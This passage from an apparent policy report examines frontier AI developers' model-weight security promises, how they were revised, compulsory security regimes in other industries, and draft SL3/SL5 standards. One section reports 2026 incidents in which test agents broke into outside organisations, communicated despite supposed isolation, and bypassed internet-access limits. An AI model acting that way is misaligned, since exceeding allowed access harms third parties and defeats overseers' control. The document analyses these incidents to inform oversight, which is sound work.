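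Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest attackers by arguing that a model at this level would add little to what they could already do. That argument works reasonably well for a state with its own weapons programme, but badly for a bribed engineer, who can sell the weights to someone who would gain a great deal from them. The exclusion is easier to defend on practical grounds, because stopping employees who work with the weights every day would require the strict access limits that RAND's experts argued over most. Anthropic may have decided not to claim a protection it did not have.

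Anthropic met a narrower promise than the one it had made, but its measures would still hinder many thieves. When it activated ASL-3, the company said it had put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

The largest policy revisions concern the promise to hold back a model if its developer could not make it safe enough. Three leading developers made this promise in their first policies, and weight security was among the safeguards they had in mind.

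| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if safeguards fell behind (2023) | Considers a pause, with competitors' behaviour as a condition (February 2026) | If careful developers stop alone, less careful ones set the pace |
| OpenAI | Only models rated "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" (2023) | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards (April 2025) | A rival's release limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the danger |
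| Google DeepMind | It "would put on hold further deployment or development" or add other protections (May 2024) | Its response "may involve" a hold (February 2025) | One developer's security achieves little if others do not match it |

Anthropic's change in 2026 was less sudden than it looks. The policy it replaced, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, already let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had created the same danger without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". But that policy also committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. In December 2025 METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, including those of all three companies in the table, but two months later Anthropic made its condition depend on its rivals.

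The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute strongly criticised these changes. One thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and criticised OpenAI and Meta for loosening theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

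Other revisions made the policies stricter. Anthropic added its outside reviews, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. Most of the additions require a company to examine or report more, but the losses were in the clause that would have made it stop.

### When OpenAI's strictest clause came due

OpenAI faced the hardest test on 7 August 2026, when it disclosed that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Its April 2025 framework still committed it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the large training run it had paused stayed on hold until 28 August. The company formally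 classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

This can count as a promise kept, because OpenAI stopped some work, improved its controls and then continued, roughly as the clause set out. A sceptic would reply that the halt was partial and lasted about three weeks, and that OpenAI itself decided when its controls were good enough. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the framework described security measures for the High level but gave no comparable list for Critical. If OpenAI had published one in 2025, anyone could have compared its actions with its promise.

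### AI agents that reached outside systems

The incidents of 2026 offer rare evidence of how well developers control their own computers. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In a separate investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

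On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. An Alibaba Cloud agent also acted without permission, though the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with the problem properly.

None of these agents is known to have taken a weight file, and none of the incidents broke the 2023 promise about weights. A test environment may also be much less secure than the systems where a company keeps its best model. But the incidents are relevant to two abilities that weight security requires, and the first is keeping a system isolated. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their tests were closed off from the outside world. RAND's SL5 depends on isolation, so a company that claims to meet SL5 should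 be able to prove that its isolation works.

A company also has to notice when something leaves its systems. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, even though the victim had announced the attack in the meantime. A thief copying weights would try to be harder to detect, and no victim outside the company would report the theft. Security teams may well watch the weights far more closely than they watch test machines, but the public has only the companies' assurances of this.

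The companies responded with measures no regulator had ordered. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish their own accounts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted third-party cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a successor to Astra that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

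These pauses are the best evidence that developers will stop work without a law requiring it, even when rivals could use those weeks to catch up. They also show that companies may still pause despite having retreated from pledges to do so. But each pause followed an incident that had embarrassed the company or was likely to, whereas a theft that nobody notices causes no embarrassment. The companies also chose how long each pause would last and which work would continue.

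### Learning or escape

The companies and their defenders say that a policy written in 2023 was a first attempt at managing dangers that did not yet exist, and that never revising it would mean following bad rules out of stubbornness. In their view, Anthropic learned which insiders it could stop, and all three developers learned that pausing alone would not stop anyone else. Critics reply that a promise was never a constraint if a company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Companies could have made the argument about rivals as easily in 2023 as in 2026, since everyone already knew that developers competed.

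Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its policy or weakening it if the company doesn't publish a log of changes with reasons. Better records would help, because adapting a policy and weakening it should produce different patterns of changes.

The timing of a policy revision proves less than critics suppose. If a company revised its policy four times in two years at random, the chance that at least one revision would fall in the two weeks before a given deadline is about 7.5 per cent, so Anthropic's revision eight days before its deadline looks suspicious. But revisions aren't random, and a careful company would also reread its rules just before applying them. The direction of late revisions matters more than their timing. A company that is learning should sometimes discover, shortly before a launch, that its promise was too weak,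 and delay the launch to tighten it. If last-minute changes nearly always save the company work, critics have the better explanation.

Outsiders can also test a company's stated reason for weakening its policy against what it does later. A company that drops a control because it doesn't work should adopt a better one once one exists. A company that loosens a rule because of a careless rival should restore the rule when the rival improves or falls behind. Companies could make this easy to check by publishing in advance what would cause them to tighten the policy again.

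When a company changes a security promise, an audit against the old wording would be the most revealing test of why. Suppose Larkfield has promised that no single employee can copy its weights. A week before a launch, it changes the promise to exclude its researchers, explaining that the old wording was confusing. An outside auditor could test the company against both versions and publish the results. If Larkfield passes both, it had no need to weaken the promise, and its explanation becomes believable. If it fails the old version because forty researchers can still read a spare copy of the weights, the change let it avoid either delaying the launch or breaking its promise. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators could run this comparison the next time either company changes what it promises about its weights,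 if their terms allow them to examine security and publish their findings.

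## What happened in other industries when security standards became compulsory

Congress and federal agencies have never made AI developers meet a security standard for their weights. They have imposed security standards on power companies, pipelines, defence contractors, chemical plants and hospitals, and the payment card companies have imposed one on shops. Several of these industries first relied on voluntary standards or companies' own assurances, so their history offers some evidence of what changes when standards become compulsory and outsiders check compliance. The evidence is uneven because auditors have mostly counted missing controls, and hardly anyone has measured how many attacks the controls stopped.

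### Electricity and pipelines

In November 1965 a power failure in Ontario spread into the United States and cut off electricity to more than 30 million people. The American government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the power companies set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to write them. Utilities share electricity when demand is high, so one careless company can black out its neighbours. Mitch and colleagues note that some companies did not fully follow the standards because NERC could not enforce them. NERC eventually asked Congress for authority over the industry.

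The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which drafts standards for the power grid, gained the power to enforce them after a blackout on 14 August 2003 cut off electricity to about 50 million Americans and Canadians. Investigators from the two countries traced the blackout to an Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, which had let trees grow into its lines and whose operators did not notice that their alarm system had failed. The company had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory and penalise violations, and Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator now approves them, and a violation could at first cost up to $1 million a day. The regulator approved the first cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

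Those standards had a large gap because they covered only "critical" assets and let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's security chief told the industry that only 29 per cent of the companies owning or running power plants had identified at least one critical asset. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as how much power a plant can generate.

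NERC has enforced the cybersecurity standards. In 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty against one utility group for 127 violations. The same year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the standards did not fully cover the practices in the government's leading cybersecurity guidance, as Mitch and colleagues report. Nobody has publicly reported a cyberattack that caused a blackout in the United States, but that was also true before 2008, so it is weak evidence of whether the standards work.

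Pipeline security standards stayed voluntary much longer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wrote guidelines that operators were free to ignore. GAO reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014. It also found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities, much as the power companies had done.

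On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline discovered that criminals had encrypted its business computers. They had got in with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require multifactor authentication. Colonial's pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut it down for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Before the attack, Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cyber defences.

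Before the end of the month, TSA ordered operators of critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours and to name a cybersecurity coordinator. A second directive in July set deadlines for specific controls. Operators complained that some of the controls did not suit pipeline equipment, and a year later TSA replaced most of them with outcome-based requirements. Each operator now writes a plan, gets TSA to approve it and tests its own defences against it.

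Evidence of the rules' effects is harder to find than the rules themselves. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general urged the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to track more carefully whether operators had done what its directives required. TSA has to keep renewing these temporary directives, so it proposed a permanent rule in November 2024.

In both industries, security standards became compulsory after a highly visible failure, with cities losing power in one case and petrol stations running out of fuel in the other. The theft of model weights causes no such visible disruption, and the owner may not know it has happened. If legislators wait for a comparable shock before regulating weight security, several thefts may happen first.

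### Defence contractors

The defence industry comes closest to a direct test of self-attestation, because its security requirements were already compulsory and only verification was missing. By the end of 2017, contractors that held certain sensitive but unclassified military information had to implement the 110 controls in a federal standard. Contractors attested to compliance by accepting the contract, and the Department of Defense generally accepted this without checking.

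For the US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They assessed only nine, because the other 17 had expired contracts, no relevant information or no relevant systems of their own. They found deficiencies at all nine. The deficiencies included missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities and poor protection of removable drives.

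The sample was small and the auditors did not draw it at random, so the result cannot be applied to the whole industry. Had the sample been random, nine failures out of nine would suggest that more than 70 per cent of all contractors were deficient, because at 70 per cent the chance of such a result would be only about 4 per cent. The auditors also counted a company as deficient however minor the problem, though failing to lock idle accounts is less serious than lacking multifactor authentication.

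The department had done no better than its suppliers. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying the controls before awarding contracts, and some did not know which contracts involved sensitive information. In one case, a contractor and the responsible agency left classified material on a commercial cloud service for almost two years. The auditors recommended that contractors use passwords of at least 15 characters. An official in the department's technology office rejected the recommendation. He treated the minimum standard as a maximum because he believed that federal rules barred the department from asking for more. The auditors disagreed with his reading of the rules.

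Reform came slowly. A September 2020 rule required contracting officers to verify compliance, but the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* notes that it covered only contracts awarded or extended after 30 November of that year. By 2023 the inspector general had carried out five audits on the subject and helped with five fraud investigations, according to The National Law Review, and had published a special report on contractors' common weaknesses.

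The larger reform is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors check many contractors before they can win work. Its first version, published in January 2020, would have required outside assessment of every contractor it covered, although Mitch and colleagues describe it as allowing self-attestation. The department brought self-assessment back for less sensitive work in 2021, after small firms had complained about the cost. New contracts began to include CMMC requirements on 10 November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessment. The department scheduled general outside certification to start on 10 November 2026 and full use for November 2028.

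Routine outside checks are therefore set to begin almost nine years after the deadline for the controls. It is too early to measure whether certified contractors are harder to steal from. But the history shows that companies can widely neglect a compulsory requirement for years when nobody checks compliance, and it suggests that the same could happen with a law requiring developers to protect their weights.

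### Chemicals

The most careful statistical test of a voluntary programme comes from the chemical industry, although it concerns pollution rather than security. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, partly because of the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it and submit a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. Members did not have to allow outside checks, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

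King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data on the toxic emissions that factories must report to the federal government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Total pounds would have been misleading because large plants release more and some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treats a smaller spill as an emergency. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

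King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. For example, if plants making a certain dye with 200 workers typically release 1,000 weighted pounds, one that releases 1,300 scores worse than one that releases 800. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. They compared how much members' and non-members' scores improved from year to year, controlling for the company's size, its fame, its focus on chemicals, and how dirty it and its line of business already were.

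Members of the programme started out dirtier than their competitors and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members did not improve any faster after the programme began, while non-members did. King and Lenox suspect that some firms joined for the programme's good name without doing the work, since outsiders could not tell which members were doing it.

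The finding that members did worse is not robust. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left while the programme was running, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more scrupulously than others. The more modest finding, that there was no sign of membership making a company improve faster, still holds.

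As a remedy, the programme began requiring independent verification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions in records from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

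These results weaken the case for relying on audits to solve the problem. A likely explanation is that Responsible Care told companies which management practices to have but let them set their own targets. An auditor could confirm that a company had a pollution programme even if its pollution had not fallen. Illinois's yearly audit of AI developers has the same weakness, because each developer writes the framework that the auditor checks.

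The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, were Congress's response to the danger that terrorists might attack chemical plants or steal from them. A plant with enough of certain chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. If officials judged the plant high-risk, it had to write a security plan that met 18 outcome-based standards, and inspectors checked that it followed the plan. By 2023, about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities were rated high-risk, according to the Government Accountability Office.

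The programme relied on plants to report themselves. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It had stored large amounts of ammonium nitrate, a chemical covered by CFATS, but had never reported it to the department. As far as most investigators could tell, the cause was a fire rather than theft or a terrorist attack, but the episode showed that a regulator could be unaware of a dangerous site for years.

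The department claimed that chemical plants had increased their security measures by almost 60 per cent under CFATS, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. That figure does not show how much safer the measures made anyone. In 2018, eleven years after the programme began, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* called on the department to start measuring the reduction in vulnerability.

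The programme's cybersecurity oversight had fallen further behind. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) reported that officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years and had no process for reviewing it. They also did not systematically track inspectors' cybersecurity training or skills. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations but carried out only one, setting up regular reviews of the guidance. GAO closed the other five as no longer valid because the programme had ended.

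CFATS ended on 28 July 2023, when its legal authority expired. The House had voted almost unanimously to renew it and the industry's trade groups supported renewal, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, told plants in its *CFATS Announcement* (2023) that it could no longer inspect them or make them carry out their security plans, but encouraged them to maintain their defences. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme.

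Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reported CISA's estimate that 160 inspections a month were not taking place. At that rate, inspectors had missed about 6,400 by the end of November 2026. Before the lapse, CISA also checked 9,000 names a month against the federal terrorist watchlist. By its own count, it found more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism over the life of the scheme, a small number, although the checks may have discouraged others from applying. Plants cannot consult the watchlist themselves, and GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) found that they still had no federal way to vet staff for terrorist ties.

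AI developers face the same limit when they vet staff. They can interview an engineer and call her former employers, but only a government can check what its intelligence services know about her. Some parts of weight security therefore need a public body, even if every company is willing to protect its weights.

### Health data and payment cards

The federal rules for protecting electronic health records, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), cover more than a million hospitals, doctors, insurers and related businesses, most of which have had to comply since 2005. In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on these organisations' own assessments. It rarely carried out formal audits, and those it did usually followed a complaint or a breach. When it began to audit a sample on its own initiative, it found that many lacked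 basic safeguards. In 2016 and 2017, for example, only 14 per cent of the health-care organisations it audited had adequately analysed the risks to their electronic records.

The department then struggled to keep checking compliance. Mitch and colleagues report that its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. Sixty investigators for a million organisations is about one for every 17,000. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the audits had narrowed to 8 of the 180 requirements, and that none of those 8 concerned physical or technical safeguards. A hospital could therefore pass an audit without anyone checking whether outsiders could access its servers.

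Payment card security rules are also compulsory for merchants, but private companies set them. Card fraud led Visa, Mastercard and other card companies to agree on a common standard in 2004. Merchants must follow it under their contracts with banks, and those that ignore it can face financial penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants need an outside assessment, while smaller ones may fill in a questionnaire instead. Many online shops must also pass regular scans by an approved company.

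The computer scientists Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested the scans in 2020. They built an online shop with 35 known flaws and hired six scanning services to scan it. None fully complied with the standard's guidelines for scanners, and some certified shops that still had serious flaws. The researchers then ran their own simple scanner on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status. Merchants choose and pay their scanning service, so a service that finds fewer problems may win more customers.

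Full assessments by people can also mislead. The American retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million of its customers' cards.

### Why some rules worked better than others

All of these industries had a written standard by the time their rules fell short. The problems were with who checked compliance, whether they had enough people, how the rules changed and whether the legal power behind them lasted.

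| Industry | Who checks | Capacity | Updating | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | NERC and its regional bodies | Full-time auditors and large penalties | Industry drafts, regulator approves; behind federal guidance in 2019 | Permanent law |
| Pipelines | TSA, with operators' own tests | One employee in 2014 | Rewritten after a year | Temporary directives |
| Defence contractors | Contractors themselves, then outside assessors in phases | More than 76,000 firms need outside assessment | Officials thought they could not demand stronger passwords | Contract clauses |
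| Chemicals (CFATS) | Federal inspectors | About 100 inspectors | Cyber guidance over ten years old | Expired in 2023 |
| Health data | Few audits; investigations after breaches and complaints | As few as 60 investigators | Last major revision in 2013 | Permanent law |
| Payment cards | Merchants, scanners and hired assessors | Plenty of scanners, of uneven quality | New versions every few years | Private contracts |

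The evidence against self-attestation is strong. Defence contractors and health-care organisations had both told the government, in effect, that they were complying, but auditors found that basic security measures were missing. Some of these organisations had misread the rules and others had nobody on staff who understood them, so the findings do not show that most of them lied. Frontier AI developers have plenty of staff who understand such rules, so ignorance should be less common there, but they are at least as tempted to postpone expensive work.

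It is less clear that audits improve security. Audits can reveal gaps for companies to close, and regulators in several of these industries make companies write plans for closing them. But measuring the effect would require testing the same companies' defences before and after audits began, and nobody has published such a study. The certification of Responsible Care, the narrow health audits and the card scanners all show that a check's value depends on what it examines. An auditor will learn more about the security of model weights by trying to copy them than by confirming that the company has a policy against copying them.

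The security rules for electricity, pipelines and chemicals shared a related weakness. Each regime at first let companies decide what the rules covered, and many companies said they had little or nothing worth protecting. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could do the same by leaving the spare copy on its research server out of its list of places where it keeps weights. Fixed criteria solved much of the problem for power plants. A rule for AI could treat every copy of a covered model as critical unless the regulator agrees otherwise.

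Many security professionals object that compulsory standards produce paperwork instead of security. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and stop thinking once they have ticked everything. Target's breach soon after it passed an assessment fits this complaint, as does the department's refusal to ask its contractors for longer passwords. The objection is also partly valid for AI companies, where good engineers are scarce and documenting controls takes time they could spend looking for intruders.

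But checklist requirements matter when companies haven't met them. Multifactor authentication is a basic requirement, yet Colonial's attackers used an account without it, and some of the contractors audited in 2019 had failed to use it as their contracts required. A security manager who works under the rules for classified contracts also told Mitch and colleagues that the rules' precision made them easier to follow. The complaint about box-ticking is much stronger against a long checklist for problems that differ from company to company, such as spotting a disloyal researcher. That is a reason to use prescriptive rules for the basics and outcome-based rules, tested by attempted break-ins, for the rest. TSA's revision for pipelines moved in that direction, although an operator's plan still has to satisfy an official who may know less about the equipment than the operator does.

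At 160 inspections a month, CFATS inspectors could visit each of about 3,300 plants roughly every 21 months, which is respectable. CMMC certificates last three years, and the department expects 76,000 companies to need one, so the program would require about 25,000 assessments a year. That will be possible only if many private assessors enter the business. As happened with the card scanners, checks can go wrong when the companies being checked are also the customers.

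TSA could rewrite its pipeline security directive within a year because directives skip most of the usual public consultation and expire unless TSA renews them. The same process produced a first version that suited the equipment poorly. Under CFATS, the chemical security programme, the guidance had no expiry date and became outdated, and the programme ended when its legal authority expired. A law on weight security would do better to put an expiry date on the technical requirements but not on the regulator's power to inspect.

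The end of CFATS also weakens the claim that law is more durable than a company's policy. Thousands of plants lost their legal duties in a day, even though the industry, the agency and almost the entire House wanted to keep the rules. No AI company has abandoned its whole security policy so abruptly. However, the lapse was public, whereas a company can stop following its own policy without telling anyone. The number of plants that have kept up their defences without the law would show how much their security had depended on it, but the inspectors who could have found out lost the right to enter.

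### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI is much easier to regulate than any of these industries in one respect. Only about a dozen companies had published frontier safety policies by the end of 2025. A regulator with as many inspectors as CFATS had could assign eight to each company and keep some permanently on site. It could avoid the shortages that ruined the health audits if the government can hire people who understand the systems, but AI companies can pay those people far more.

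Nuclear power is an interesting parallel because it also has a small number of companies. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators of American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research that found it highly successful. They explain that it did better than Responsible Care because it had few members, they hardly competed with one another, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a reactor to shut down. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

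There are few AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has the power to stop them if they break their promises. A voluntary scheme for protecting model weights would therefore start with only one of the institute's three advantages. Congress could add a second by creating such a regulator, which might make the industry's own inspections more honest as well as adding official ones.

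AI developers change their systems faster than these industries do, which weakens the comparison. A power station or chemical plant may run for decades with much the same equipment, and officials still let their guidance become outdated. An AI developer may rebuild its computing clusters and change how it trains models within a year or two, so a detailed rule for a particular kind of server could be out of date before the first inspection. Limits on who can read the weights, and on how much data can leave a system, should last longer because they don't depend on the hardware.

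The largest difference between these cases and protecting model weights is the type of attacker. Most of the failures involved basic controls that would matter against a criminal gang or a lone hacker, at roughly SL1 to SL3 on RAND's scale, so they provide little evidence about SL4 and SL5. Nuclear operators must have armed guards, but a federal regulation expressly exempts them from protecting their reactors against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign state, on the reasoning that national defence is the government's job. Defence contractors are the exception, since foreign intelligence services have targeted them for decades, and auditors found basic controls missing at every contractor they assessed.

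Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which kind of regime gives the best security. They also warn that some features of these regimes may reflect political bargains rather than deliberate design, and they do not offer any regime as a model to copy. They found that weak verification or too few staff was associated with more security gaps, but this finding is based on seven American cases and their own judgement of each.

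A regulator could avoid the same gap in the evidence for model weights by having testers try to reach each developer's weights before a rule took effect and every year afterwards. The testers would use the same methods each time, and the regulator would publish how often they succeeded. With only a dozen developers, the numbers would be small and readers might guess who had failed, so the companies would probably resist. But without a measurement from before the rule, nobody could tell later whether it had made the weights harder to steal.

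## Whether a standard for weights can be written, checked and met against state attackers

A regulator that sent testers to every AI developer would first have to tell the companies what it expected, in wording that an inspector and a company's lawyers would read the same way. That is difficult even for a control that nobody disputes, such as limiting who can copy the weights, which the regulator could write as a prescriptive rule or an outcome-based one.

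| | Prescriptive rule | Outcome-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Possible wording | At most 20 named employees may copy the weights, and each copy needs approval from two of them, using separate hardware keys | No single person, inside the company or outside it, can obtain a full copy of the weights |
| Evidence | The list of names, the approval log and the keys | An account of every route to the file, and the results of attempts to use them |
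| Main weakness | A company can obey it and leave another route open | The inspector and the company may disagree about which routes are realistic |

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could obey the prescriptive rule on its main storage system and still lose its weights through the spare copy on its research server, unless the rule covered every copy. It would fail the outcome-based rule as soon as anyone found the server. If Larkfield deleted the spare copy and the remaining danger were an administrator who could forge a colleague's approval after several weeks of secret work, it would satisfy the prescriptive rule. Under the outcome-based rule, an inspector would have to decide whether anyone could work on the forgery for that long unnoticed, even though Larkfield's engineers know the approval system far better than she does.

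The two rules also work differently as attackers improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that attackers could adopt new AI tools quickly while defenders wait for evaluations and approvals. If criminal gangs gain skills that only states used to have, a fixed list of controls will stop fewer gangs, but a company that follows the list will still comply. An outcome-based rule would require the company to do more without new rulemaking, but the company couldn't know in advance how much compliance would cost.

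*From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines how detailed the legislation, regulation and voluntary standards for frontier AI should be. It recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding detailed rules as regulators learn. Weight security can probably move to detailed rules sooner than most of AI safety, because much of it is ordinary computer security, for which governments have written controls for decades.

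### What existing standards leave blank

The main American source of such controls is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that contains CAISI. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, is a general catalogue of controls for threats ranging from human error to foreign intelligence services. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a rough equivalent, such as the SP 800-53 baseline for high-impact systems.

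In May 2026 NIST also finished revising a stricter set of controls for contractors whose information foreign states may target. The revision added 80 controls and came with procedures for assessing them, according to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. But the highest level of the defence department's certification scheme still uses 24 controls from the 2021 version, and the department will need another rulemaking to change that.

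NIST wrote its catalogue for organisations of every kind, so many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. The control on two-person approval applies to whichever commands the organisation selects. A developer could omit the command that copies its weights and still satisfy the control. Lists written for AI can have the same fault. In one table of controls, RAND tells companies to encrypt weights and restrict access to "authorized personnel only", but Larkfield could authorise all forty of its researchers. A compulsory rule would have to specify these details.

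Developers have also picked different standards. Mitch and colleagues list six sources that inform the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, including NIST's catalogue, RAND's levels and the accounting profession's SOC 2 reports. An inspector comparing the three companies would first have to translate each policy into common terms.

NIST is trying to fill some of the blanks with overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for AI developers, and mentions model weights among the components to cover. By 20 October 2026 the project had released a concept paper and one annotated outline, which is for organisations that use predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes a moderate-impact system, meaning one whose failure would have serious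 effects but not severe or catastrophic ones, whereas the case for regulating weights rests on severe or catastrophic failures.

In October, CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA for dealing with AI agents that act without instructions. The practices flag the copying of model weights as a particular concern and recommend independent outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. However, the agencies count an agent as instructed if an attacker has tricked it, so if a thief persuaded one of Larkfield's agents to send him the weights, that would not be the kind of incident the practices address.

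Congress may give some of this work legal force. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* says that the 2026 defence act directs the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys, and that the Pentagon is expected to consider NIST's guidance.

### SL3 and SL5 on paper

A regulator that wanted to require SL3 now has a detailed text to start from. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls adapted from NIST's catalogue. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible for criminal groups and insiders. RAND expects that a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

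SL5 is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a nonprofit effort whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean that either company endorsed the draft. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

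The draft puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, inside the isolated network that SL5 requires. Researchers may experiment in the wider network, but only tested and digitally signed programs can run inside an enclave. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must have passed the strictest vetting. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing data should keep thieves from removing the weights even if every other defence fails.

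To illustrate such a limit with invented numbers, suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the company wants a thief to need a year to get them out. The enclave could then send out about 63 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, that is nearly 16,000 tokens a second, enough to write roughly 300 answers at once at 50 tokens a second each. This might serve a research group, but it would be far too little for a product with millions of users. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only three months, so the company would have to set the limit even lower.

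The limit would also obstruct training across several sites, because the company would have to carry large updates between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be safe enough to use instead.

The draft adopts the construction standards for rooms that hold secret government intelligence, but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. This gap matters especially for a compulsory rule, because unless a customer or regulator added an outside check, only the company would be vouching for its claim to have an SL5 building.

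A rule about weights alone would also not cover know-how. The Task Force's draft protects research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have defined five separate security levels for such insights.

### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
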